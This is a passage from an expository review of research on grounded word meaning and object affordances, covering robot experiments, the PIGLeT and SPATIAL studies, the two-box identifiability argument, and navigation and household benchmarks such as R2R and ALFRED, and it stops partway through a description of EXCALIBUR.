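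The practice was more useful when the agents went on to learn household tasks. After the same amount of further training, Nagarajan and Grauman's agent put a pan on the stove and turned on the burner in 19 per cent of attempts, while no rival exceeded 2.25 per cent. It put objects away in drawers or cabinets in 27 per cent, compared with 10.75 per cent for the agent that had practised approaching objects.

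These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Learning Affordances from Interactive Exploration using an Object-level Map* (2025) attributes the low success rate to the agent's lack of a map. Without one, the agent could not recognise an object it had already tried, so it collected few labels. The paper presents a newer method that keeps a map of individual objects.

Other researchers have trained systems on labelled pictures instead of having robots act on objects. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, start with a network that represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared space. They draw a line between the vectors for an affordance, such as "movable", and its opposite. If a picture falls nearer the "movable" end of the line, the system classifies the object in it as movable. After training, the system was right about familiar affordances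 94 per cent of the time for familiar kinds of object and 86 per cent of the time for new kinds. For new affordances it was right only about 60 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI that had no such training, scored over 80 per cent.

When the researchers held one affordance back and then supplied 16 labelled pictures for it, average accuracy rose from about 70 to over 92 per cent. So a system can recognise many affordances without having acted on anything, provided that somebody or something else supplies the labels. For newly discovered affordances, a vision-language model supplies the labels from a picture of the object alone. But the picture doesn't show how wide the robot's gripper is or how much it can lift. These labels can indicate what is generally liftable, but the robot would still have to find out what *it* can lift.

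### Actions that achieve an intended result

What an object affords can also change from moment to moment. An apple affords slicing only to an agent holding a knife. Nagarajan and Grauman's network did not account for what the agent was holding, and they suggest adding this in future work. Such conditions are easy to include in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, because the agent's whole situation is described as a state, which can include the knife.

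Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, define affordances in these terms. They begin with an "intent", which is the result that an action is supposed to have. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the intent *Iₐ*(*s*) gives the desired probabilities of the possible next states, and P(· | *s*, *a*) gives the actual ones. The pair (*s*, *a*) counts as an affordance if

*d*(*Iₐ*(*s*), P(· | *s*, *a*)) ≤ ε

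Here *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and ε is the error one will accept. Suppose the intent of grasping is to have the cup in the hand for certain, and grasping from a given position works nine times out of ten. The distance *d* is then 0.1, so grasping is afforded from that position if ε is 0.2 but not if ε is 0.05.

The definition applies whether or not the result is worth having. A coffee machine affords making coffee, they say, even to an agent that should be going to bed. Gibson made a similar point about his postbox. The definition is broader in one respect than the triple of object, behaviour and effect, because it does not require an object. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid can move left anywhere except beside the left-hand wall.

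Knowing which actions a situation affords makes it easier to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Khetarpal and colleagues trained models of a small world with a wall down the middle, then tested the models on a step towards the wall that was longer than any in the training data. An ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through the wall. A model that first checked whether the step could achieve anything had learned that it couldn't, so it made no prediction.

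In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined the definition with language models. They gave a language model a written description of coloured blocks on a simulated table. The model listed the possible actions, then predicted the results of only those actions. A planner used the predictions to look for a way to move the blocks close together.

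Ruling out impossible actions can greatly shorten a search. If a task requires one particular sequence of four actions and there are 20 to choose from at each step, a random search needs 20⁴, or 160,000, attempts on average. If only three actions are afforded at each step, it needs 3⁴, or 81. But if the model rules out an action that the task requires, the search never succeeds. One proposed version therefore occasionally tries the excluded actions.

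With three blocks, the planner that considered every action found no rewarding state within its limit of four simulated searches. The planner that considered only afforded actions found one after 2.75 searches on average and completed the task in five steps. It needed only two steps when a program supplied the correct affordances, so the language model's list helped but was far from perfect. These are averages over only four runs. With seven blocks, the planner that considered only afforded actions again earned more reward, 0.21 compared with −0.84, though its results varied widely.

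The language model had never moved a block, so its knowledge of what can be moved came from its training text and the researchers' prompt, which included the rule that a block is movable only when nothing is on top of it. The robot system SayCan had earlier filtered a language model's suggestions similarly, using learned estimates of whether each skill would succeed.

In the 2026 paper, Khetarpal and colleagues also prove that if an agent performs nearly as well as possible on tasks of up to *n* steps, its choices must contain an approximate dynamics model of the actions it is afforded. The model's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so it is about half as large for an agent that performs this well on tasks four times as long. The theorem does not depend on how the agent acquired the model, so it would apply equally to a copy of the agent that had never acted.

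### Who chooses the actions and effects?

In nearly all of this work, designers decided in advance what the robot could do and which results counted. Şahin's robot could make seven movements, with two possible outcomes, success and failure. People labelled the effects of iCub's actions. Baltazar's software found its own groups of effects, but only among the measurements its designers had chosen. Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had specified the intents beforehand, and in 2026 they were still supplying them through prompts.

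This limits what a robot can learn from experience. Baltazar measured speed and contact, so it could have dropped many cups without learning anything about breaking. It also could not have learned the word "fragile" from any number of descriptions, because its network had no variable that properly matched the word's meaning.

Montesano and colleagues argue that a robot that had to learn everything from scratch would face an overwhelming number of possibilities, and they compare its basic skills to those of a newborn. Babies are also born with some abilities they didn't learn by experiment, such as a grasping reflex and a sense of pain. But a child's repertoire grows as she learns. Once she can pour, she can discover that a jug can be emptied, and she can notice that the floor is wet without anyone having listed "wet" as a possible outcome.

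For that reason, these robots are better evidence about how action helps learning than about whether it is necessary. They learned from their own attempts which objects roll, slide or block the way, but their designers supplied much of what a child might discover by acting. The 2026 paper suggests that a program could use recordings of what agents had done to write tests for whether an action had achieved its purpose. Designers would then have less to specify, and an agent could use the tests without having made the recordings itself.

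## Learning word meanings from simulated interaction

The robots described so far learned at most a few dozen words, and their designers had given them a variable for almost everything those words described. A language model, by contrast, has a huge vocabulary but no data from objects. In the early 2020s, researchers began to ask what records of actions and their effects could add. This section examines two of their experiments. PIGLeT combined such records with a language model, and SPATIAL tested whether a network could learn affordances from them without any words. The networks were tiny by today's standards, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The experiments still matter because most later work has left the same question open.

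### How PIGLeT works

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *PIGLeT*, first taught a model what actions do to objects, then connected it to English. They used AI2-THOR, a simulated house with 125 kinds of object and 20 actions, and represented each object as a list of 42 attributes. These include the object's name, its mass and size in eight ranges, and its temperature as hot, cold or room temperature. Most are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the object is broken, sliced, filled with liquid or made of glass.

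A program steered a simulated robot through household tasks with randomly chosen objects, such as brewing coffee, frying food and throwing one object at another. From 20,000 runs, the researchers extracted 280,000 cases in which an action changed at least one object. Each case consists of the action and the objects' attributes before and after it.

They trained a dynamics model on these cases. It encodes each object's attributes as one vector and the action as another. A small network combines the action's vector with those of up to two objects to produce new object vectors. A decoder then converts these back into attributes. The model processes two objects together because what happens to one may depend on the other. For instance, turning on a tap fills a cup only if the cup is underneath.

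The language half was a small model with 117 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia and books. To connect the halves, the researchers paid people to describe 2,000 further cases in English, with one sentence each for the starting situation, the action and the result. They used 500 cases from this collection, called PIGPeN, for training, 500 for validation (checking the model during development) and 1,000 for the final test. They kept 30 kinds of object, including mugs, out of the training cases.

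### One sentence, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, the robot is holding a mug of water near a sink. Suppose the sentence is "The robot empties the mug."

1. The dynamics model receives the attributes of the mug and the sink and turns each list into a vector. The mug's list includes its name, the fact that the robot is holding it and the fact that it contains liquid.
2. The language model reads the sentence and produces a vector for the action. Training on the 500 cases has taught it to produce vectors that the dynamics model can use in place of the simulator's own commands.
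3. The dynamics model combines this vector with those of the mug and the sink.
4. The decoder writes out the new attributes. The mug no longer contains liquid, and the sink is unchanged.

PIGLeT got this example right, but the comparison model, Google's T5, predicted that the sink would be emptied as well. In a second task, the models received the simulator's command instead of a sentence and had to describe the result in English. PIGLeT wrote that the mug became empty, while T5 wrote that the sink did.

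PIGLeT was less reliable at writing than at predicting. People rated its summaries 0.22 for faithfulness to what had happened, on a scale from −1 to 1. A small version of T5 scored 0.15, and summaries written by people scored 0.71.

### Why did PIGLeT win?

The table shows the percentage of objects in the final test of the prediction task for which each model got every attribute right. T5-11B, the largest version of T5, is about 100 times the size of PIGLeT. It learned from the same 500 cases, with the attributes written out as text. "New" objects are of a kind that was missing from those 500 cases.

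| Model | All objects | Familiar kinds | New kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGLeT | 81.1 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| T5-11B | 64.2 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
| Copying the starting attributes | 25.5 | 29.9 | 24.0 |

Zellers and colleagues take these results as evidence that PIGLeT learned word meanings through interaction. But mugs counted as new only because they were missing from the 500 annotated cases. The 280,000 cases used to train the dynamics model included them, and one of the scripted tasks was to pick up a mug and put it under a coffee machine. T5 had been trained on text about mugs but had no simulator data on them. On familiar kinds of object, where both models had simulator data, PIGLeT led by only 4.3 points. The overall scores imply that about three quarters of the test objects were of new kinds, so most of PIGLeT's advantage came from objects for which only PIGLeT had simulator data.

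We can't tell how much of the difference between PIGLeT and T5 comes from PIGLeT's design and how much from its having 560 times as many cases to learn from. Training T5 on all 280,000 cases would have made the comparison fairer, and this was possible because the paper already had a way of writing attributes and actions as text.

Without pretraining on the 280,000 cases, PIGLeT scored only 10.4 per cent on the validation set, compared with 81.8 per cent for the full version. Copying the starting attributes scored 27.4 per cent on the same set, so the version without pretraining had not even learned to reproduce its input reliably. Some of the gain from pretraining must therefore have come from practice at reading and writing lists of 42 attributes, which requires no knowledge of how actions affect objects. This makes the gap weaker evidence than it appears that learning about action effects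 was essential.

The researchers also built two rival designs that did the physical reasoning inside the language model. These scored 53.9 and 35.3 per cent with parts from the pretrained dynamics model, and 6.8 and 11.3 per cent without them. The data on action effects therefore helped every design a great deal, but the rivals still did worse than T5, so how a model connects such data to language evidently matters too.

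T5 compares better with PIGLeT when each attribute is scored separately. It correctly predicted whether an object would end up broken 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 99.0 per cent for PIGLeT and 94.8 per cent for copying. PIGLeT's lead was much larger on size, at 92.3 to 83.9 per cent. The all-or-nothing score penalises a model equally for putting an object in the wrong size range and for failing to predict that a vase will break, but predicting the break matters more to anyone interested in affordances.

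### Taking the word "mug" out of the text

To test PIGLeT on words its language model had never read, the researchers trained a new copy of the language model on Wikipedia and books after removing every sentence that named one of the 30 held-out kinds of object. This removed the word "mug", which with its variants normally occurs more than 20,000 times in that text. With this copy, PIGLeT still correctly predicted what would happen to mugs 80 per cent of the time. Across all objects it did better than T5-11B, though on the held-out kinds it scored about seven points below the ordinary PIGLeT.

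This is good evidence that a model can predict what happens to an object without having read about it, but weaker evidence that the model has learned the word. The model receives the mug's attributes along with the sentence, and there are never more than two objects. If the robot empties the mug, and the objects are a mug full of water and a laptop, a model unfamiliar with the word "mug" can ignore it and still answer correctly, because a laptop can't be emptied. A harder test would give the model a full mug and a full bowl, and have it predict what happens when the robot empties the mug.

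Calling any of this grounding in Harnad's sense is also a problem, because the entry that marks an object as broken is itself a symbol. The simulator ties that entry to simulated events, which a dictionary does not do, but it also supplies the hard part of the connection, so PIGLeT never has to recognise a broken vase from the look of the pieces.

PIGLeT also did not choose its actions in the house. A program selected all of them, so PIGLeT was closer to the carried kitten in Held and Hein's experiment than to the walking one, even though the paper cites that experiment as evidence against learning passively. The researchers found that exploration had to be purposeful to produce enough interesting cases, but the people who wrote the program decided how to explore.

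### Predicting the paths of pushed objects

In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022) removed the list of attributes. In each simulation in their dataset, SPATIAL, one of 39 objects, such as a ball, bottle, book, bowl or mug, gets a single random push or throw in an empty room. For up to four seconds, the simulator records 60 times a second the positions of the eight corners and the centre of an imaginary box that fits around the object and turns with it.

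A network learned to predict the next 8 or 16 positions of each path from the first part, without any words or affordance labels. The researchers then stopped training the network and used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to find out what information it carries. Each probe predicted whether an object afforded one of six things: sliding, rolling, stacking, containing, being grasped by wrapping a hand around it, or bouncing. The test used objects that the network had not trained on, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

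The network had seen objects roll and bounce, but never one object stacked on or placed inside another. The probes still did better than chance on stacking and containing. The researchers concluded that a network can learn about affordances it has never observed by predicting how objects move.

They also tested an untrained network with the same structure and random weights, and a vision network trained to predict movement from ordinary 2D video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

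| Affordance | 3D coordinates, trained | 3D coordinates, untrained | 2D video, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 59.2 | 61.2 | 59.6 |
| Roll | 66.5 | 66.3 | 56.0 |
| Stack | 64.7 | 63.4 | 58.0 |
| Contain | 66.5 | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| Wrap-grasp | 67.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Bounce | 82.6 | 76.0 | 73.9 |

The untrained network beat the trained vision network on all six. A random network scrambles its input but preserves some of the information in it, which a probe can learn to use. Here the input was very informative because the corners of the box give the object's height, width and depth. A plate has a flat box, a bottle has a long thin one and a ball has a cube. All seven objects labelled as bouncing were balls, and nearly all the stackable ones were also labelled as able to slide. A probe could do fairly well on "stack" by detecting flat-sided objects, without any information about what happens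 when one is put on top of another.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained version is the fair way to measure what it learned from predicting movement. Training raised the score by just under three points on average. It made almost no difference for rolling, and the trained network did slightly worse on sliding. Containing best supports the researchers' conclusion, because training added seven points there. But only eight of the 39 objects were containers, and four of those were in the test, so a couple of unusual bowls could have changed the result.

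A further test gives more reason to think that the trained network had learned something about rolling. Merullo and colleagues reran ten simulations, changing one thing at a time, such as the object's mass, the force of the push or whether the object could rotate. These interventions can show which features the probe's output depends on. Stopping a round object from rotating had the biggest effect on whether the probe classed it as rolling or sliding, as it should. The output also depended somewhat on how far the object travelled, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "roll" but tends to go with rolling in the training data.

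The evidence for an advantage of 3D data has also weakened. In a companion project, *Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2022) had people decide which of 24 verbs, such as "fall" and "tumble", described short clips of a scripted agent handling objects. Even a simple classifier could recognise some verbs, such as "fall", from raw 3D paths, and pretraining helped with finer distinctions such as "roll" and "slide". In *Comparing Trajectory and Vision Modalities for Verb Representation*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2023) compared 2D and 3D inputs using the same kind of network for both, which the SPATIAL experiment had not done. They scored how well each network ranked clips that fitted a verb above clips that didn't. The 3D paths scored 83.4 out of 100 and the 2D images 81.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Images were worse for "fall" but better for "roll".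 Recognising the verb for a clip is a different task from judging what an object affords, but the result suggests that some of the vision network's poor performance in SPATIAL was due to its design.

PIGLeT and SPATIAL both suggest that data about action effects is useful, though SPATIAL's evidence is weaker than its headline result implies. Neither shows whether a learner benefits from choosing its own actions, because a program chose the actions in one and the other used random pushes and throws.

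### Experiments since 2025

Later work by Ma and colleagues included a control that PIGLeT lacked. Their model learned words by predicting pictures of an action's outcome. To test whether it benefited simply from having more pictures to predict, they trained a second model on the same pictures but shuffled the descriptions among examples that began with the same scene, so that a picture of a sliced banana might go with a sentence about peeling it. The captioning examples kept their correct sentences. The researchers then replaced the correct outcome picture with a wrong one and measured how much this lowered the probability each model assigned to the right word. The probability always fell more for the model trained with matching descriptions, for nouns as well as verbs, so the match between action and outcome mattered, not just the pictures.

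Their experiment also shows a limit of pictures taken before and after an action. Training the model to work backwards from outcomes let it learn verbs for results, such as "open", in roughly 30 per cent fewer steps, but brought no such saving for verbs describing how someone does something. Film or another record of the movement should help with those. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the movements add, using recordings of robot arms steered by people. The movements added only 0.059 bits of information about the verb in the instruction to what the first and last pictures gave, while the pictures added 0.282 bits to what the movements gave. Most of the movements' contribution was for "move" and "put", with almost none for "fold".

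Other work gives language models more direct access to a simulator. *Growing Through Experience* (2025) describes collecting episodes from physical simulators and training language models to prefer those that reached their goal. *SIMPACT* (2025) instead builds a physics simulation of the scene when the model is about to act, so the model can try out a plan before a real robot carries it out. Like PIGLeT, *SIMPACT* leaves the physics to a separate component. This is useful for handling objects, but it doesn't show whether the language model itself has learned anything about them.

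The learner chooses its own actions in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025). A simulated robot with wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors receives commands such as "push red cube". It earns a reward for carrying out the command and, in some versions, also for actions from whose results it learns something new. Whenever it achieves one of the possible goals, even one it was not told to achieve, a simulated tutor names what it has done.

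The robot trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands. With curiosity rewards, it could carry out 85.1 per cent of the rest after 60,000 rounds of training. Without them, it could carry out 41 per cent at that point and 80.8 per cent after 120,000 rounds. Curiosity roughly halved the training needed but wasn't essential. Both versions chose their own actions, so the experiment compared better and worse ways of choosing. Tinker and colleagues didn't train a second robot on the curious robot's recordings, so nobody knows how much it could have learned from them.

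### Separating choice from data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested game-playing agents in an experiment modelled on Held and Hein's work with kittens. One agent played Atari games and learned from its own play. A second, passive agent had the same structure but different random starting weights, and learned from the same data in the same order. In most games, the passive agent ended up playing much worse than the active one.

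The passive agent did worse because the active agent played well and seldom made bad moves, so the data contained few examples of them. The passive agent could overrate a bad move and never correct the error by trying it. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent came closer to matching it. The difference shrank substantially when a tenth to a fifth of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at half. Acting helped here, but in a game one mistaken move leads to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes. Someone who wrongly thinks a vase is a cup doesn't face the same chain of errors when answering a question about it.

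An agent whose actions affect its rewards may also practise different answers from one whose actions don't, and that practice could explain much of any advantage in later learning. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a game with two buttons. In one version, both copies got the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster, but a third copy that only practised the same answers gained nearly as much.

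Schulz therefore ran a second version in which both copies of each pair trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards consistently followed one sequence of answers again learned faster afterwards, in all 16 pairs. Since neither copy had chosen its answers, choosing can't explain the difference. Like the result with shuffled sentences, this shows that a learner benefits when outcomes match actions.

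A test for word meaning could combine these ideas using four learners in a simulated kitchen.

| Learner | Who picks the actions | Do outcomes match actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser | The chooser itself | Yes |
| Reader | The chooser | Yes |
| Scripted learner | A fixed program | Yes |
| Shuffled learner | The chooser | No |

The reader would receive everything the chooser received, including the motor commands. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that recordings of robots can contain these commands, which the carried kitten never had. All four learners would get the same number of interactions and then the same few hundred sentences. They would then be tested on picking out objects and predicting what would happen to them, with objects and word combinations that were new to all four. They would carry out instructions in a separate test, so that skill at moving didn't count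 as knowledge of words.

If the chooser and the reader began with identical weights and made identical updates from identical data, they would remain identical, because acting can affect a network of this kind only through the data it produces. The reader should therefore start from different weights, as Ostrovski's passive agent did, and the researchers should repeat the experiment with the roles swapped. Any advantage for the chooser would then come from having picked actions that suited what it, rather than the reader, still had to learn.

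Suppose a type of cup breaks when dropped from above a certain height, somewhere between 1 and 128 cm. A chooser that starts in the middle and halves the range each time will find that height to the nearest centimetre in seven drops. A program that uses seven evenly spaced heights will narrow it only to a 16 cm range. This is a good reason to let learners choose. But a reader given the results of the chooser's seven drops learns the height just as precisely. It is worse off only if it already knew about that cup and needed to learn about bowls instead.

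If the chooser and the reader scored equally well and both beat the scripted learner, choosing would matter only as a way of getting good data. If the chooser beat the reader, that would be evidence that learners benefit from choosing for themselves. The researchers could conclude that learners *have* to choose only if the reader still fell short however many choosers' records it received.

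## Why moving around may not be enough

An agent that chooses its own actions can still learn only what those actions reveal. Many of the best-known tests of embodied agents let the agent walk and look around but not touch anything, so it can't find out what handling objects would reveal. Even if an agent follows instructions well in such a test, we can't tell from that how many of the words in them it has learned.

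### Tasks that need only movement

*Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) defines a planning problem by a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal state. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In vision-and-language navigation, each state is a location, the agent can move between locations or stop, and the instruction describes the route. In the best-known version, Room-to-Room (R2R), the agent follows directions that people wrote for routes through photographed homes. Under the standard criterion, which *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) also uses, the agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal.

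In object-goal navigation, the agent gets only the name of a kind of object, such as "chair", and explores until it finds one. In embodied question answering, the agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and looks for the car before answering. The original version, *Embodied Question Answering* (2017), had 172 possible answers, all of them colours, rooms or objects. Francis and colleagues compare five families of task that combine vision and language, and only one requires the agent to manipulate objects.

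To do well at the others, an agent has to connect words with places ("kitchen"), directions ("left"), spatial relations ("next to"), visible qualities ("red") and kinds of object it can recognise by sight ("chair"). This is a large and useful vocabulary, and an agent that gets one of these words wrong will often end up in the wrong place or give the wrong answer. But it can misunderstand "heavy" and still succeed. If the room has only one table, "stop by the heavy table" and "stop by the table" lead to the same spot.

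### Learning words by bumping into things

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents that started with no language and learned words by walking up to objects. They put an agent in a room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction, such as "pencil" or "striped". The agent saw the room as a stream of 84-by-84-pixel images. It earned a point for selecting the right object and lost one for selecting the wrong object. The 59 training words described shape, colour, pattern, relative size and relative shade.

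The agent learned nothing from rewards alone, even after millions of attempts. It began to learn when the researchers also trained it to predict things such as what it would see after its next movement or which instruction word went with its current view. Predicting the next view requires a kind of dynamics model, but in a room where the objects don't move, the agent's own movement causes nearly everything the model has to predict.

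The agent could then follow instructions that paired familiar colours and shapes in new ways. After learning "larger" and "smaller" with ten shapes, it applied the words almost perfectly to five others. It did less well with "lighter" and "darker" on new colours, though still better than chance. With lessons of increasing difficulty, one agent learned to pick an object of one colour that was next to an object of another colour, or an object in the room with a certain floor colour.

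Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained a similar agent on 56 words. They also tested how agents interpreted a new word. For example, an agent that had met the word "dax" only with black pencils had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to go by colour. A clear preference for shape, which children have, appeared only when an agent was trained on 20 shape words and no colour words. Linda Smith's two-year-olds, by contrast, extended a new name differently depending on how they had moved the object, and these agents had no way of moving objects.

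The agent in this second study had eight actions, all of them ways of moving or turning. In Hill and colleagues' list of instruction types, "pencil" meant "Find and bump into a pencil," and the bump ended the attempt. Hermann and colleagues describe their agent as picking objects up, but it too did nothing with an object after selecting it. The selection earned a reward or penalty depending only on whether the object matched the instruction. The agent could "pick" a fridge as easily as a balloon, and it never used a knife to cut anything.

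A learner could get the same information by pointing at pictures while somebody says "right" or "wrong". The agents learned what many words apply to, and they had to find those things in a changing three-dimensional view, which is harder than sorting photographs. But nothing in their experience showed them what a hammer can do that a banana can't. Hill and colleagues accept in a footnote that there is more to knowing a word's meaning than identifying something it applies to.

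### The two boxes

Two sealed cardboard boxes look exactly alike from every angle, but one is full of books and the other is empty. As with the box of feathers or lead, the visitor can't tell which is which by looking.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different observations. Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ be the visitor's movements and *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ the views that follow. For every sequence of movements,

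P(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ, full) = P(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ, empty)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a box is full after she has looked at it equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the left side of this equation to the right, which is 1. If she started at 50 per cent, she will still be at 50 per cent after a year of looking. A bigger brain or a better learning method would not help, because the equation does not depend on how she processes the views.

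Suppose a robot arm lifts an empty box on 95 per cent of attempts and a full box on 5 per cent. One failed attempt raises the probability that the box is full from 50 to 95 per cent.

This argument doesn't yet establish anything about meaning, because someone who knows what "heavy" means can't pick out the full box by eye either. To reach a conclusion about meaning, we have to imagine a learner who has only ever looked at things and who hears a guide call some boxes "heavy". The word might mean hard to lift, warm inside or valuable. If none of these properties has ever made a difference to anything she has seen or heard, apart from the guide's use of the word, she can't work out which one he means. She then doesn't know what the word means, in addition to being unable to apply it to these boxes.

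"Fragile" works similarly. A glass vase and a good plastic copy may look the same until somebody drops them. Dropping a glass vase destroys it, so the result is useful only if the learner can apply it to other vases. "Empty" depends on the container, since the visitor can look into an open cup but would have to lift or shake a sealed carton. Verbs of change pose a different problem. The visitor sees open doors and closed doors, so she can learn both adjectives. But if nothing in the house moves, she never sees anyone or anything *open* a door, and she can't tell by looking whether the hinges work or the doors are glued in place. The same goes for "break", "pour" and "melt".

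Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* that moving through R2R doesn't alter the homes, so an agent can examine the view from each neighbouring position before it decides where to go. This doesn't work in a simulator where the agent can slice a potato, because it has to slice the potato to see the result and can't undo that.

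### Ways round the argument

Walking is also an action with its own affordances. A learner can find out by walking which gaps it fits through, which steps it can climb and which surfaces support it. Words such as "narrow", "steep" and "blocked" could get much of their meaning from this. Walking can even reveal things that looking doesn't, as when Gibson's man walked into the glass door. The two-box argument therefore still allows the visitor to learn some affordance words. Navigation tests rarely require this kind of learning, though. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) point out in *Shifting the Baseline* that the software tells agents in R2R which moves are available, so they don't have to discover that a wall blocks their way. The robot built by Şahin's group did learn by driving into balls, but the balls then rolled away, so it was acting on objects with wheels instead of hands.

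Two real boxes also rarely look exactly alike. A full box may sag, and large things usually weigh more than small ones, so a learner could estimate weight from appearance. But somebody can discover that sagging boxes are heavier only by knowing both how the boxes look and what they weigh, and the visitor knows only how they look. If people who have lifted boxes label enough pictures for her, she can become good at spotting heavy ones, but she will still misjudge unusual cases, such as a large crate of packing foam.

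She could also read the label. If one box says "books, 20 kg" and the other says "empty", her observations differ and the equation no longer holds. This reply matters most in practice, since few recent agents start without language. The two-box argument therefore doesn't apply directly to a learner that has read what people write about lifting things. But books don't give the weight of this unlabelled box, so a visitor who has read them may know what "heavy" means and still have to try lifting the box to find out whether it is heavy.

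### Navigating without looking

A good score on a navigation test may not show that an agent has learned even the words that the visitor should be able to learn. Thomason and colleagues retrained a standard R2R agent with some of its inputs missing, using two training methods. In one, the agent always followed the correct route, whatever it would have chosen. In the other, it followed its own choices and learned what it should have done. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agent reached the goal in unfamiliar homes.

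| What the agent received | Trained on correct routes | Trained on its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Images, instruction and its last move | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| Instruction and last move | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| Images and last move | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| Last move only | 17.1 | 3.2 |

After training on correct routes, the agent did better without images than with them. An instruction such as "walk past the bar and turn right" suggests a sensible path to someone who can't see the bar, because routes through homes resemble one another. When the agent learned from its own choices instead, it did better with images, probably because it saw more of each home and had more training. So images could help, but an agent could also reach a respectable score for the time without connecting the word "bar" to an actual bar.

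Question answering had a similar weakness. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) describes a program that answered questions about a house without entering it. It found the same question, or the most similar one, in the training data and gave the most common answer. It was right 48.5 per cent of the time. The best agent that moved through the house scored 53.6 per cent when it started 10 steps from the object, but only 44.3 per cent when it started 50 steps away. All but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data, and some answers were much more common than others. According to Thomason and colleagues, half of the answers about the colour of a bathtub were "grey".

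*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) replies that a program like this can't find anything, and that agents which do reach the right object deserve more credit for their answers. That is reasonable, but reaching a car doesn't show that the agent then read its colour from the image. Questions that can't be answered from the text alone solve more of the problem. In another dataset, IQUAD, researchers randomised the objects' positions. A program with only the text scored 41.7 per cent, no better than guessing, while one that also had a map of the objects scored 88.3 per cent.

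Agents have since become much better at finding their way. On the original R2R, *P3Nav* (2026) reports 76 per cent success in unfamiliar homes. *PoseVLN* (2026) reports 64.6 per cent on a harder version, in which agents move freely instead of jumping between fixed points. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model reached about 90 per cent on the harder version, though it could study example routes beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The model still did badly on long journeys with several stages. These results leave little doubt that a machine can follow directions. But the directions hardly ever require an agent to understand "heavy" or "fragile", so the results don't show whether it can learn what those words mean.

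### Tasks that change things

Mohit Shridhar and colleagues released ALFRED, a household benchmark, in 2020 to test more of the vocabulary. An agent receives a goal such as "Put a chilled pan on the counter", usually with step-by-step instructions. It chooses from a fixed set of movements and manipulations, and marks the target object in its camera image. The scoring compares the objects' final states with those after a correct run, so an agent that brings a warm pan fails. *AgentSpec* (2026) gives other examples, including putting a heated apple in the fridge and cleaning a mug before placing it on the coffee machine.

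The first agent completed 4.0 per cent of the tasks in familiar rooms and 0.4 per cent in new ones. In *ESCAPE*, Qian, He and colleagues (2026) report that their agent completed 65.1 per cent in familiar rooms and 60.8 per cent in new ones. Without the step-by-step instructions, their agent completed 61.2 and 56.0 per cent.

It is less clear how much these agents have learned about heating or cleaning. When Kim and colleagues scored each stage of a task separately, their best agent succeeded in new rooms at 98.5 per cent of the heating stages and all of the cooling stages, but reached the right location only 67.1 per cent of the time. People usually have the opposite difficulty, finding it harder to cook than to walk to the cooker.

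The way agents act in ALFRED helps to explain this. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses among ten interaction commands, including heat, cool, clean and slice, and hand-written routines carry them out. The model needs to know that "chilled" calls for the cooling command, but not what cooling does to a pan. It also has to match free language to the simulator's list of objects, so it might have to choose "DiningTable" for "white table", which isn't on the list. *AtomTree* also reports that planning errors caused 68.7 per cent of an earlier system's failures on tasks requiring more than seven steps, which suggests that much of ALFRED's difficulty lies in putting the right commands in the right order.

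ALFRED does give verbs of change something to refer to, since a potato ends up in slices and a lamp comes on. But it would not help with the two boxes, because an agent uses the same command to pick up heavy and light objects.

### Questions that require lifting

Zhu, Kapoor and colleagues built a test much closer to the two boxes in *EXCALIBUR*. Their agent has a jointed arm and can choose how hard to grip an object. It explores a simulated house for 2,500 steps without knowing what it will be asked. It then answers 20 questions, such as whether there is a silver spoon heavier than the egg. Now that it knows the questions, it may go back into the house and then answer them again.

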